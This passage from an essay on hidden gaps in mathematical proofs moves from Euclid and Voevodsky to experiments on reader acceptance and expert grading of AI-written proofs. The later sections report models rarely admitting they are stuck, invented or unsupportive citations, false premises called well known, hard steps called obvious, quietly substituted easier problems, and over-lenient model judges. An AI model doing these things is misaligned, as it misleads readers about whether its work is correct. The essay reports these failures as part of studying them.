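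Since DF = DG, the angles DFG and DGF are equal. In Euclid's diagram, the angle EFG contains DFG, and EGF is only part of DGF, so EFG is greater than EGF. But if D and G are on opposite sides of the line EF, EFG no longer contains DFG. Murphy and colleagues supply another argument for this case. If each of the two equal angles is α, EFG is x and EGF is y, then the angle DGE is α + y and the angle DFE is 360° − α − x. Both are angles of triangles, so both are less than 180°. Therefore α + y is less than 180° and α + x is greater than 180°, so x is greater than y. The proposition is true, but this part of the proof is harder than the part Euclid gave.

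LeanEuclid's check is weaker than the earlier audit's in one respect. Lean cannot fully certify the solver's results, so readers have to trust the solver as well as Lean's kernel for the steps that Euclid left to the diagram.

### Which rules did Euclid use?

The two audits covered the same 48 proofs but reached different verdicts, mainly because they allow Euclid different rules. I.9 is the clearest example. E has a rule that lets the user choose on which side of the line through two circles' centres to take their crossing point. With that rule, Euclid's proof would need one extra phrase, placing P on the opposite side of AC from B. P would then differ from B, and BP would run inside the angle.

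Beeson and colleagues considered a stronger circle axiom of this kind and rejected it. They admit that it would repair I.9, but they think it would amount to assuming that midpoints and perpendiculars exist, which Euclid was trying to prove. They also object that E describes only the plane, and Euclid did not limit himself to that.

Euclid's text can't settle the matter, because he wrote down neither set of rules. For the same reason, I.1 has gaps on either reading. E provides a good explanation of why these gaps did so little harm. Its fixed set of sound rules covers nearly all of them, and competent readers seem to have followed something like those rules without knowing it. That is different from checking the steps, which nobody could have done against E's rules before 2009, and I.24 remains incomplete even by those rules.

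Such rules are also surprisingly hard to write down correctly. Beeson and colleagues report that Isabel Luengo and John Mumma each proposed a formal system to capture what a reader sees in a diagram, and that Nathaniel Miller showed both to be inconsistent, meaning that they prove contradictions. Mumma's system was called Eu, and the later system E builds on it but avoids the inconsistency. Miller's own system avoids the problem by making the user consider every arrangement a construction might produce. According to Avigad and colleagues, the number of cases can explode, which makes the proofs very different from Euclid's.

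The auditors of Book I made the same sort of mistake. Euclid often reasons about "equal" figures, roughly meaning figures with the same area, so the auditors needed axioms for joining and cutting figures. Two of their first axioms sound obvious: joining equal triangles along a common side gives equal quadrilaterals, and cutting equal triangles off equal quadrilaterals leaves equal remainders.

However, two triangles joined along a side can form a quadrilateral with a dent in it. The cutting axiom then allows someone to "cut off" a triangle that lies in the dent, outside the figure, and the remainder can come out larger than the original. The two axioms contradict each other. Beeson and colleagues found the problem when they tried to prove that their axioms hold in the ordinary plane with coordinates, and they repaired it by restricting the first axiom. Any statement follows from contradictory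 axioms, so HOL Light and Rocq could have accepted a proof of a false theorem even with both kernels working correctly.

### Audits of modern research

Modern papers contain far fewer diagrams than Euclid, and the mathematicians who write them know what a formal proof is. In 2020, Peter Scholze requested a formal check, known as the Liquid Tensor Experiment, of a theorem that he and Dustin Clausen had proved as part of a plan to rebuild parts of analysis with tools from algebra. He wrote at the time that he suspected nobody else had dared to go through the details.

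The volunteers needed about six months to check the part that worried Scholze most, and they finished the whole theorem in July 2022. He reported that the argument was correct apart from the usual small imprecisions. The most useful discovery came from Johan Commelin, who led the team and found that an elementary construction could replace a deep result in the original proof.

Other checks have found more serious problems. Sébastien Gouëzel found a gap in a proof Vladimir Shchur had published in 2013 while formalising a result in geometry. They repaired it together in 2019, and the theorem turned out to be true. In December 2024 Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist who leads a project to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, described a worse case. Two colleagues formalising background material for the project had found that a key lemma in a 1965 paper by Norbert Roby appeared to be false.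 A branch of algebraic geometry relied on that paper, but another published argument could replace the lemma.

Mathematicians found the most famous errors of this period without a proof assistant. Vladimir Voevodsky, a Fields Medalist, described two of his own in a 2014 article published by the Institute for Advanced Study. The first was in a paper that mathematicians had been studying in seminars and using in their work since 1993. In 1999–2000, Voevodsky lectured on the material while Pierre Deligne, another Fields Medalist, took notes and checked each step. Voevodsky noticed only then that a key lemma was wrong as stated. He eventually proved a weaker and more complicated lemma, which was enough for every application, and published the corrected argument in 2006.

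He thought this was more than bad luck. In his view, mathematicians hardly ever check a technical argument in detail if it comes from a trusted author and resembles arguments they know to be correct. Both features make an argument more persuasive, but they don't make readers any more likely to spot an error.

The second, worse error was in a theorem that Voevodsky and Mikhail Kapranov published in 1989 about infinity-groupoids, algebraic structures that encode the shape of a space. In 1998 Carlos Simpson circulated an argument that the main result could not be true. Voevodsky and Kapranov had already considered a similar objection and convinced each other that it didn't apply, and Voevodsky kept believing the theorem until the autumn of 2013.

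Voevodsky gives two reasons why the dispute stayed unresolved for fifteen years. Simpson had a counterexample but couldn't say which step of the proof was wrong, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the mistake was in the proof or the counterexample. Voevodsky and Kapranov also had strong reputations by then, and although other researchers stopped using the theorem, nobody confronted them about it. The list of Voevodsky's papers in the Institute for Advanced Study's *Publications* now carries a warning that the main theorem is false. A discussion on the Category Theory Zulip, an online forum for mathematicians, mentions later work that shows the specific mistake, after others had refuted the result only indirectly.

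A proof assistant would have helped here even though people found the error without one. If Voevodsky and Kapranov had tried to formalise their proof, they would have got stuck at the faulty step, which Simpson could not show them.

Nautilus' *In Mathematics, Mistakes Aren't What They Used to Be* reports Voevodsky's estimate that an hour spent on a new idea called for another 19 hours of making sure it was right. He told Quanta Magazine (2015) that he feared mistakes would accumulate, since a flaw in one proof passes to every proof that depends on it. He began to work with a proof assistant and spent much of his later career developing foundations of mathematics suited to one.

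### When different things count as equal

Many gaps in modern papers are less dramatic and come from ordinary notation. *Grothendieck's use of equality* (Buzzard, 2024) examines the habit of writing an equals sign between objects that are not strictly the same.

The sets ℝ² × ℝ and ℝ × ℝ² are different, because the elements of the first have the form ((a, b), c) and the elements of the second have the form (a, (b, c)). Almost any mathematician would still call them equal, since the elements carry the same information and there is one obvious way to match them up. Alexander Grothendieck used the equals sign this way in the texts with which he rebuilt algebraic geometry in the 1960s. He described such objects as "canonically" the same, and used that word hundreds of times in the first volume without defining it.

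Buzzard encountered the consequences in 2018 while formalising a basic fact about schemes, the central objects of Grothendieck's geometry. He needed a lemma about localisations, which are number systems enlarged to allow certain divisions. One can enlarge the whole numbers by allowing division by 6, or by allowing division by 2 and then by 3. The two resulting systems match perfectly, but 5/6 in the first corresponds to (5/2)/3 in the second, a fraction whose numerator is itself a fraction.

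An undergraduate, Chris Hughes, had already proved the lemma in Lean for localisations built in one step. Buzzard needed it for localisations built in two, and Lean could not apply it to those. He first tried to transfer the lemma from one kind to the other, which took many tedious results that had no other use. He also hit an unexpected obstacle, because one of the maps in the lemma did not preserve multiplication, so the standard argument for matching the two versions did not cover it directly.

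A student, Ramon Fernández Mir, found a better solution in 2019 by following a suggestion from Neil Strickland. He described localisations by what they do instead of how someone builds them. A system A is a localisation of R that allows division by the elements of S if it meets three conditions:

1. Every element of S has an inverse in A.
2. Every element of A is a fraction r/s, with r from R and s from S.
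3. An element r of R becomes zero in A exactly when rs = 0 for some s in S.

Fernández Mir proved the lemma from these conditions alone, so it applied to every localisation at once. The description is not difficult, but the original argument did not include it. Buzzard therefore thinks that formalising mathematics will sometimes require new mathematics, even when the old results are correct.

He says he is not accusing anyone of error. Every argument of this kind that he knows of can be completed, and he regards the habit as useful because it spares mathematicians a lot of pointless bookkeeping. But he objects that it can mislead readers into thinking there is nothing to check.

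He worries more about cases in which mathematicians call something "canonical" even though it depends on a real choice. One standard construction in algebra takes the difference of two elements, which could be b − gb or gb − b, and neither is more natural. Class field theory, a branch of number theory, has two "canonical" maps between the same pair of groups. They differ by an inversion, and specialists in different areas prefer different ones. Someone who combines results from papers with opposite conventions can get a wrong sign even if both papers are right, and some authors don't make clear which convention they use.

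As with Euclid, whether a step counts as a gap depends partly on the rules. In *Grothendieck's Equality vs Voevodsky's Equality*, Eckl (2026) replies to Buzzard using homotopy type theory, the framework behind Voevodsky's foundations. Its univalence principle turns suitable matchings between objects into equalities, so some of the equations that Lean rejects are legitimate there. Buzzard doubts that this captures what Grothendieck meant, because in homotopy type theory two things can be equal in more than one way. Homotopy type theory also doesn't remove the ambiguity about signs, and Eckl agrees that authors should record the choices they make.

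### How many of the errors mattered

These findings differ greatly in severity. In the table, a "repairable gap" is a missing or faulty step in the proof of a true statement, a "wrong statement" is a false lemma in a work whose main results still hold, and a "false theorem" is a false main result.

| Work | How the problem came to light | Repairable gaps | Wrong statements | False theorems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
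| Euclid, Book I, with strict axioms | formalisation | dozens, and two proofs that needed replacing | none reported | 0 of 48 |
| Euclid, Book I, with the rules of E | formalisation | several small ones, and I.24 | none reported | 0 of 48 |
| Clausen and Scholze's theorem | formalisation | minor imprecisions | none reported | 0 of 1 |
| Shchur's 2013 theorem | formalisation | 1 | none reported | 0 of 1 |
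| Roby's 1965 paper | formalisation | – | 1 lemma | none reported |
| Grothendieck's use of equality | formalisation | many, not counted | none claimed | none claimed |
| Voevodsky's paper, in use from 1993 | a colleague's step-by-step check | – | 1 lemma | none reported |
| Kapranov and Voevodsky's 1989 paper | a counterexample | – | – | 1 |

In these cases, formalisation found many gaps and one false lemma, but no false theorems. The one false theorem was found instead through a counterexample, a method that cannot reveal a gap in the proof of a true theorem.

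The numbers don't measure how often published theorems are false, because nobody picks proofs to formalise at random. Formalising a proof takes so much work that people mostly choose important results they already believe. *Large-Scale Formal Proof for the Working Mathematician* (2023), a report on a project that used the proof assistant Isabelle, cites Buzzard's complaint in 2019 that even the most impressive formal proofs dealt mostly with simple objects or with nineteenth-century mathematics. Such results have been read and used so widely that most of their serious errors would have surfaced long before anyone formalised them. Specialised papers with only a handful of readers have had no such test, and hardly anyone has tried to formalise them.

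## Reader experiments: what makes people accept an argument

Voevodsky thought that mathematicians check an argument less carefully if it looks familiar and comes from an author they trust. Studying the history of a proof can't test this, because nobody can go back and show the original readers the same proof without the author's name. An experimenter can test it by showing one version of an argument to some readers and a slightly different version to others.

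Some of these experiments measure acceptance, meaning whether readers believe the conclusion. Others measure whether readers understand the argument or notice a wrong step. A change in presentation that makes more people accept a true theorem may do no harm, so only an experiment that includes wrong arguments can show that a change misleads readers.

### Captions and famous names

Young's inequality is a theorem about a curve that rises steadily from the origin. One region lies under the curve, between 0 and a on the horizontal axis. Another lies to the left of the curve, between 0 and b on the vertical axis. The areas of the two regions add up to at least ab, the area of a rectangle with sides a and b. For the line y = x, with a = 1 and b = 2, the areas are 1/2 and 2, which total 2.5, while the rectangle's area is 2. In a picture, readers can see that the two regions cover the rectangle.

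Inglis and Mejía-Ramos, in *On the persuasiveness of visual arguments in mathematics*, showed such a picture to 56 research mathematicians in the United States and 58 mathematics students at British universities. About half also got a paragraph describing the picture, which the experimenters wrote to add no deductive argument. Of the 62 people who saw the paragraph, 32 said the evidence made the theorem "definitely true", compared with 11 of the 52 who saw only the picture. Among the mathematicians alone, 19 of 28 gave that answer with the paragraph and 9 of 28 without it.

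To test whether the paragraph had just told people where to look, the experimenters ran a second study with 24 mathematicians and 39 students, and added arrows to the picture that pointed out its important features. The version with the paragraph still convinced more people. Inglis and Mejía-Ramos suggest that mathematicians distrust pictures as evidence but worry less when they read the same content as text. But the paragraph also explains why both areas belong to one curve, which may have helped some readers follow the argument. The study measured only whether people accepted an argument for a true theorem, so it doesn't show that captions hide errors.

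The students were harder to convince than the mathematicians. Across both versions, 15 of the 58 students chose "definitely true", compared with 28 of the 56 mathematicians. In an earlier study by the same pair, students typically said that a picture is not a proof, while researchers considered how easily they could turn the picture into one.

That earlier study also tested the effect of a famous name by telling half the readers that a visual proof came from J. E. Littlewood, a celebrated British mathematician. Researchers who saw his name rated the proof almost 20 percentage points more persuasive than those who didn't, but the name had no such effect on students. In *The effect of authority on the persuasiveness of mathematical arguments*, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos (2009) found that students also respond to authority in some situations, and concluded that a name matters only when readers already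 have doubts. In *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof*, nine mathematicians judged identical arguments differently depending on whether they thought a colleague or an undergraduate had written them. These results fit Voevodsky's suspicion, but none of the studies measured how many errors readers miss because they trust the author.

Acceptance is also hard to measure. *How persuaded are you?* (Inglis and Mejia-Ramos, 2008) identifies at least five ways to interpret the question in its title. For example, someone may rate how likely the conclusion is and ignore the quality of the argument. The instructions in the caption experiment therefore told readers to judge only the evidence in front of them.

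### When mathematicians disagree about a proof

Experts are better than beginners at finding definite mistakes. In Inglis and Alcock's *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, 12 mathematicians and 18 first-year students judged six short proofs while a camera tracked their eyes. The mathematicians reliably rejected the three proofs that had clear mistakes, but the students did not.

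But the mathematicians disagreed about the other three proofs and split six to six on one. One complained that this proof had "a lot of assumptions sort of hidden under the hood", though he thought it was probably valid. Another couldn't tell which definitions of the logarithm and the exponential function the author was using. Their disagreement was about gaps and how much an author may leave to the reader.

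Twelve people are too few to show how common such disagreement is. In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013) asked 109 research mathematicians whether a single argument in undergraduate calculus was a valid proof, and the mathematicians disagreed substantially. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the argument, and those who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it.

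The experimenters then showed those who had accepted the argument a reason that other mathematicians had given for rejecting it. Most didn't change their minds, though many probably would have if they had just overlooked a flaw. Inglis and colleagues conclude that mathematicians have no single standard of validity. The result isn't conclusive, because people can also be stubborn about a judgement they have just made, but the two audits of Euclid similarly reached different verdicts because they allowed different rules.

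The disagreement has limits. In *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, Weber and Czocher (2019) gave 94 mathematicians five arguments. The mathematicians strongly agreed about the typical proofs but split over a visual argument and a computer-assisted one, and they knew that colleagues might not share their verdict. Davies, Alcock and Jones (2021) found that mathematicians also broadly agree on how to describe what they mean by a proof. Mathematicians also seem to agree about which proofs explain well. In *Mathematicians’ assessments of the explanatory value of proofs*, by Mejía Ramos, Evans and colleagues (2021), 38 mathematicians compared several proofs of one proposition, and their judgements of explanatory value matched very closely.

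Eye movements give some idea of what the experts do differently. In Inglis and Alcock's study, the students spent 55% of their reading time on formulas, and the mathematicians spent 45%. Both groups spent about the same time on the formulas, but the mathematicians spent longer on the words, which carry most of the logic. The mathematicians also looked back and forth between neighbouring lines more often. Inglis and Alcock interpret this as trying to work out the unstated reason for each step, which is how a reader would find a gap.

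Even so, experts don't always insist on a deduction. Inglis and Alcock report that the eight mathematicians Keith Weber observed checking proofs sometimes convinced themselves of a step by trying examples, although trying examples can't prove a general claim such as that n(n + 1) is always even.

Beginners do much worse at judging proofs. Weber (2008) describes a study by Annie and John Selden in which eight undergraduates judged four attempts to prove that if 3 divides n², then 3 divides n. At first they did no better than chance. In another study, only six of 13 mathematics students rejected a flawed proof, and only two of those six had a sound reason.

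Inglis and Mejía-Ramos note that the Seldens' students tended to accept an argument if they could easily understand it, whether or not it proved the claim. This is close to the worry about easy explanations from AI, but it comes from only eight students. Their judgments also improved once the interviewer's questions made them reconsider, so their first verdicts understated their ability to detect flaws.

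### The feeling of understanding

People often think they understand something until they try to write it down. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* recounts how they asked people to rate from 1 to 7 how well they understood 48 items, such as zips and can openers. The participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of the items work, answered a question that required real understanding, read an expert's explanation and rated their understanding again.

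People rated their understanding lower after trying to explain, and the drop was larger for mechanisms than for facts such as capital cities, for film plots or for procedures such as cooking pasta. The study measured how well people thought they understood, and checked this mainly against their own later ratings. Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, adds that ordinary people's explanations are full of gaps and often inconsistent, and that scientists may not be so different.

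The usual interpretation is that people mistake a rough outline for a full mechanism. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that they may instead take "How does this work?" to mean "How do I use it?" Someone who knows how to use a zip may then give a high rating in good faith, and lower it on learning that the question was about the teeth and the slider. On either interpretation, people misjudge how well they know the steps until they have to produce them. Formalising a proof has a similar effect, because it makes someone supply steps that had seemed too obvious to write down.

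*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that AI may worsen the illusion of understanding, because people feel they know whatever they can easily look up and may mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one. The older experiments did not test this prediction.

Irrelevant detail can also make an explanation more satisfying. In 2008 the psychologist Deena Weisberg and her colleagues reported that non-experts liked poor explanations of psychological findings better when the explanations included irrelevant neuroscience, but neuroscience experts did not. Later experimenters replicated the effect with text, but most attempts to show that pictures of brains persuade people have failed. These studies measured satisfaction, which is closer to acceptance than to understanding.

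Findings about charts have a similar history. A 2014 study by Aner Tal and Brian Wansink reported that adding a trivial chart made people believe more strongly that a drug worked, presumably because charts look scientific. *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?* (2017) describes four attempts to replicate this, which together suggest that the chart helped people understand how well the drug worked. A picture may therefore increase belief for a good reason, and researchers can't rule that out by measuring belief alone.

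### Answers that come with an AI's explanation

By 2024, experimenters had found that a language model's explanations could mislead people. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites a study by Si and colleagues in which people who read ChatGPT's explanations judged less accurately when its answer was wrong. It also cites evidence that some people make the opposite mistake and reject advice from models much more accurate than they are, even when the advice comes with an explanation.

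*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger, preregistered experiment with 308 people. Each answered eight yes-or-no questions with help from "Theta", a fictional AI whose responses the researchers had prepared. Theta was wrong half the time. Some responses gave only an answer, and others added an explanation, links to sources or both.

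In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) used harder material, consisting of mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Their participants had finished high school but mostly could not solve the problems. Each judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong. One group of 25 saw only the answers. Other groups of 25 also saw the model's chain of thought, a summary of it, an argument for the answer written afterwards by another model, or arguments for and against the answer.

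Both experiments measured acceptance of right and wrong answers separately, so they also give a rough measure of error detection.

| Study | Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Kim and colleagues | explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Kim and colleagues | sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Kim and colleagues | explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |
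| Palod and colleagues | nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Palod and colleagues | chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Palod and colleagues | summary of it | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Palod and colleagues | argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Palod and colleagues | arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, participants accepted wrong answers more often than right ones when they saw only the answer. They probably already leaned towards the wrong answers, because the researchers had picked questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right. Adding an explanation made participants accept both right and wrong answers more often. They rated the justifications for right and wrong answers almost identically, at 5.52 and 5.51 out of 7.

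Explanations nevertheless raised overall accuracy slightly, from 44.5% to 47.7%, because they increased acceptance of right answers by 11 points and of wrong ones by less than 5. On these figures, explanations would lower overall accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than about 70% of the time. Even so, explanations led readers to accept more wrong answers, which is a problem for someone whose job is to catch errors.

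Sources worked better, although people clicked on them in only about a quarter of cases. People also accepted wrong answers less often when the explanation visibly contradicted itself. For example, one explanation claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. But only three of the twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves, and the researchers had not planned the contradictions.

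In Palod and colleagues' experiment, showing people the chain of thought increased their acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and did not change their acceptance of wrong ones. These figures don't support the paper's claim that chains of thought make people accept answers regardless of whether they are right. Showing an argument for the answer did raise acceptance of wrong answers, and showing arguments on both sides lowered it, but each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so chance could easily produce differences this large.

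When readers found a chain of thought helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time, compared with 35.6% when they found it unhelpful. But they judged the answer correctly less often when they found the chain helpful (55.8% of cases) than when they didn't (66.7%). These readers' sense of being helped was therefore a poor guide to whether the answer was right. The researchers did not control which chains seemed helpful, so this doesn't show that helpfulness causes mistakes.

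Both teams used existing models, and did not train one on human feedback, which can make people accept more errors.

### Noticing a missing step

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested how much harder it is to notice a missing premise than a contradiction, which is visible on the page. Each of 800 people saw one picture with a short description of a situation, an AI's verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, and the AI's reasoning. Some of the reasoning was sound. In other cases the researchers had left out an important step, inserted a contradiction or invented a detail.

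People reported an error in 69.0% of the chains with contradictions and 66.3% of those with inventions, but in only 39.4% of those with a missing step. They also reported one in 15.5% of the sound chains, so the 39.4% probably includes some lucky guesses. People agreed with the verdict almost as much when a step was missing (4.00 out of 7 on average) as when the chain was sound (4.21). Park and colleagues also found that omissions were the most common error in the unedited reasoning of six AI models.

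Confident wording also made people report errors less often. They reported errors in 50.4% of chains with hedged wording, 47.0% with neutral wording and 40.5% with confident wording. These averages appear to include the sound chains, so part of the drop may be fewer false alarms, but the effect was largest on chains with missing steps. Confident wording did not noticeably change how much people said they trusted the AI, so a survey about trust would have missed the effect.

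Moral questions are an awkward test because readers may reasonably disagree about whether a step needs stating. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some people may have thought an omitted step was too obvious to mention. Referees face the same problem when deciding which gaps to allow in a proof.

Explanations can help people find errors if they make checking easy. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes earlier work finding that explanations reduce blind acceptance only when checking the AI's advice is easier or more worthwhile than trusting it. This may be why sources and obvious contradictions helped Kim and colleagues' participants while fluent explanations did not.

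*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that presentation can help readers check reasoning. In the study, 125 undergraduates each checked ten solutions to school-level word problems. For each solution, they said whether it was correct and, if not, which step was wrong. One group read ordinary text. Another saw the same steps as a diagram, with quantities in boxes and arrows for the operations between them. The diagram group judged 85.6% of solutions correctly, compared with 73.5% for the text group.

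That comparison is weaker than it looks because nine of the ten solutions contained an error. Someone who rejected everything would have scored 90%, better than any group did, so a layout that merely made people suspicious would have raised their scores. The diagram group found the faulty step 85.2% of the time and the text group 66.1%. This difference is harder to explain by suspicion alone, because the solutions had four to seven steps and a guess would usually be wrong.

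The diagram may explain only part of the improvement, because it came with coloured quantities, a summary of the problem and buttons for stepping through the solution. A third group had these features with ordinary sentences and found the faulty step 79.3% of the time. Zhou and colleagues changed only the layout, whereas other researchers have timed people checking solutions from models trained to write checkable ones.

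## Graded AI proofs: how often a convincing proof is wrong

Checking a research proof takes a specialist, unlike a school word problem, which an undergraduate can check. Since 2025, several groups of mathematicians have graded AI-written proofs much as they would referee a colleague's paper. The proofs are in ordinary mathematical prose, so catching a wrong step depends on the reader.

### What experts accept

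*IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025) collects 77 research-level problems from 44 mathematicians, who described 23 of them as open. Models may search the web and run mathematical software. The mathematician who wrote each problem scores the answers from 0 to 3 without knowing which model wrote them. Among the ten models in results from 2026, GPT-5.4 did best, completely solving an estimated 49% of the problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 46%, and GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 each reached 32%. These are estimates because a statistical model fills in the scores of ungraded answers.

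The models almost never admitted they were stuck, even on the open problems, although users strongly prefer an honest admission to a convincing mistake. GPT-5.4 fell short on about half the problems, and most of those answers presumably looked finished. It made at least some progress on 91% of the problems. But across all the models, about 10% of solutions showed a fundamental misunderstanding of some mathematical concept.

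Models also make mistakes in textbook mathematics. For *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) recruited 48 experts to grade proofs by five models on 272 problems from advanced undergraduate and early graduate courses. A proof passed if it was logically complete apart from minor gaps in the writing. The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs overall and 86.4% of those by the best model, Gemini 3.0 Pro. Results varied by subject. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed on every differential equations problem, where there is often a standard recipe, but on only 27.3% of combinatorics problems, where a proof often has to construct something new.

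In the First Proof project, mathematicians test AI systems on questions from their own research that they have answered but not yet published. *First Proof* (2026) released ten such questions in February 2026, too few for a benchmark, and the organisers did not grade the answers. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), expert reviewers judged about five of OpenAI's solutions correct, and a majority of assessors accepted six by Aletheia, an AI agent from Google DeepMind.

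*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports on the stricter second round, held in June 2026. The organisers ran four systems on ten new problems, and about 30 specialists refereed the 39 proofs without knowing which system had written each one. A proof passed if it needed at most minor revisions. It could contain a gap if the referee was confident that a mathematician in the field could fill it and that nobody would need to check the repair. This is a practical test of whether a gap is harmless. Seven of the ten problems had at least one proof that passed.

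In October 2026 the organisers tested five systems on ten more problems, and this time wrong proofs could receive negative scores, so leaving a problem blank was better than getting it wrong. First Proof (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved seven. ProofCouncil, an academic team's program that calls several models repeatedly, solved nine. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that MerLean solved four, Anthropic's Siege solved three, and Humanize, which used the open-weight model Kimi K3, solved none. Siege declined five problems and was right on three of the five it attempted, a lower rate than GPT-6 Astra's seven of ten. Declining therefore did not make Siege's answers more reliable than GPT-6 Astra's, though five answers are too few to settle the matter.

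The correct proofs were not especially readable. Even ProofCouncil received negative average scores for exposition on a third of its answers.

These projects counted wrong proofs but did not directly measure how persuasive the proofs were. The graders were specialists who often already knew a correct solution, so a reader without that advantage would probably accept more of the wrong proofs.

### When models do the grading

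Expert grading is slow (QEDBench alone took more than 1,000 hours), so developers often use models to judge proofs instead. Gonzalez and colleagues had seven models grade the same proofs as the experts. Four clearly graded too generously, averaging 0.18 (Claude Opus 4.5) to 0.36 (Llama 4 Maverick) above the experts on a scale from 0 to 1.

Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2% of the proofs, while the experts passed 67.7%. If both figures cover the same proofs, then of every 1,000, Llama passed 902, while the experts passed 677 and failed 323. Llama therefore passed at least 225 proofs (902 − 677) that the experts failed, which is a false positive rate of at least about 70% (225 of 323).

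Model judges can do much better. In An, Ye and colleagues' *QED* (2026), one AI agent writes a proof and another, given only the problem and the finished proof, checks it. The checker accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and specialists agreed with it on all 17. This is encouraging, but a checker that is wrong in 16% of its acceptances would still have about a 5% chance of getting 17 in a row right.

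Agreement among several models is weaker evidence that a proof is correct than it may seem. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) warns that model judges may share errors, so their agreement does not show how many wrong proofs they accept. Schmitt and colleagues also found that different models sometimes took the same mistaken shortcut, and a user could take that agreement for independent confirmation.

### Proofs of false statements

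Experts can disagree about whether a true theorem's proof leaves out too much. False theorems avoid this problem because any apparent proof of one must contain an error. For the test in *BrokenMath* (2025), a language model altered theorems from advanced competitions to make them false but plausible, and an expert checked the results. For instance, the true claim that n(n + 1) is always even could become the false claim that it is always divisible by 4, which fails when n = 1.

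GPT-5, the best model tested, accepted the false statement 29% of the time. Another model graded the answers, but this was easier than checking a proof because it mainly had to decide whether the answer had accepted the statement. Several remedies lowered the rate, but none eliminated the problem.

*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) extends the test to false versions of claims from recent research papers. A model scores zero if it claims to have proved the false statement. It scores two points if it acknowledges that it found no proof or changed the statement, even if it does not identify the original as false.

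### Where the faults hide

First Proof's referees repeatedly found that AI systems proved the routine parts of an argument in meticulous detail and skipped the hardest steps. Schmitt and colleagues noticed that a wrong solution often contained one confidently stated false claim or extra assumption that made the problem much easier.

Some of these faults are obscured by a citation. One problem in First Proof's second round concerned coins that each come up heads with probability p and have weights that add up to 1. The task was to find the values of p for which, whatever the weights, the total weight of the heads is at least p with probability at least p. This fails for p = 0.4, for example, because with three equal weights the total reaches 0.4 only if at least two coins come up heads, which has probability 0.352. A system from the University of California, Los Angeles, based its proof on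 a lemma attributed to published work. The referees could not find the lemma in the cited sources and constructed a counterexample to it. They flagged wrong, unsupportive or invented citations in 12 of the 39 proofs.

Other proofs present a false assumption as background knowledge. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (Banerjee and Bhattacharjee, 2026) describes an example from First Proof's first question, about a probability distribution from quantum field theory. The question was whether adding a fixed smooth function to the random field gives a distribution that assigns probability zero to the same events (an equivalent distribution), and the answer is no.

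Gemini 2.5 Flash argued that it does. It asserted that the distribution is equivalent to a simpler one, the Gaussian free field, which is false in three dimensions. It called this equivalence "a fundamental result in constructive field theory", but whether the equivalence holds is what the question was testing. The Gaussian free field does stay equivalent to itself after a smooth shift, so if the assertion were true, the original distribution would also stay equivalent to itself.

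A model may also describe the hardest step of its proof as obvious. The fifth question required a new version of the slice filtration, a tool that topologists use to break objects with symmetries into layers, and a proof about connectivity. In one attempt, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote that a connectivity result "follows directly from the definition" and appealed to a "standard argument". That argument was for the older version, and the model would have had to work it out again for the new one.

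Some AI proofs have gaps very similar to Kempe's. The eighth question was about smoothing a surface with corners. A model correctly showed how to smooth it near each corner, but never checked that the separate smoothings were compatible where they overlapped. Kempe made the same mistake with his two colour swaps. Mohammed Abouzaid, the mathematician who set the question, observed that such a proof looks complete.

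The gaps in Euclid's Book I were less harmful than those in AI proofs, since they mostly concerned facts visible in the diagram and led to no false propositions. AI systems often leave out the hardest step, where a false conclusion is most likely. This is especially misleading because mathematicians usually skip the routine steps, so a reader used to their proofs may assume that a step without much detail is easy. Many AI proofs also state a false premise openly and describe it as well known, whereas a misleading sketch leads readers to supply one without noticing.

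An unjustified premise should be easier to find when the proof states it. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee searched eight proofs by Gemini 2.5 Flash for phrases such as "well-known" and "clearly", then asked a model whether each claim needed support. This exposed an unjustified assumption in four of the proofs. They found one in each of the other four by reading, including a real theorem applied where its conditions did not hold. Eight proofs by one fairly weak model aren't enough to show how common each fault is, but searching for suspicious phrases or checking that citations exist would miss some of them. A proof assistant would catch them because it doesn't let anyone apply a theorem without proving that its conditions hold.

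Models also sometimes solve an easier problem than the one they were given. An and colleagues saw them strengthen an assumption, weaken a conclusion or prove only a special case. Every step may then be correct, so a reader has to compare the result with the original problem to notice the change.

### Stronger models and harder problems

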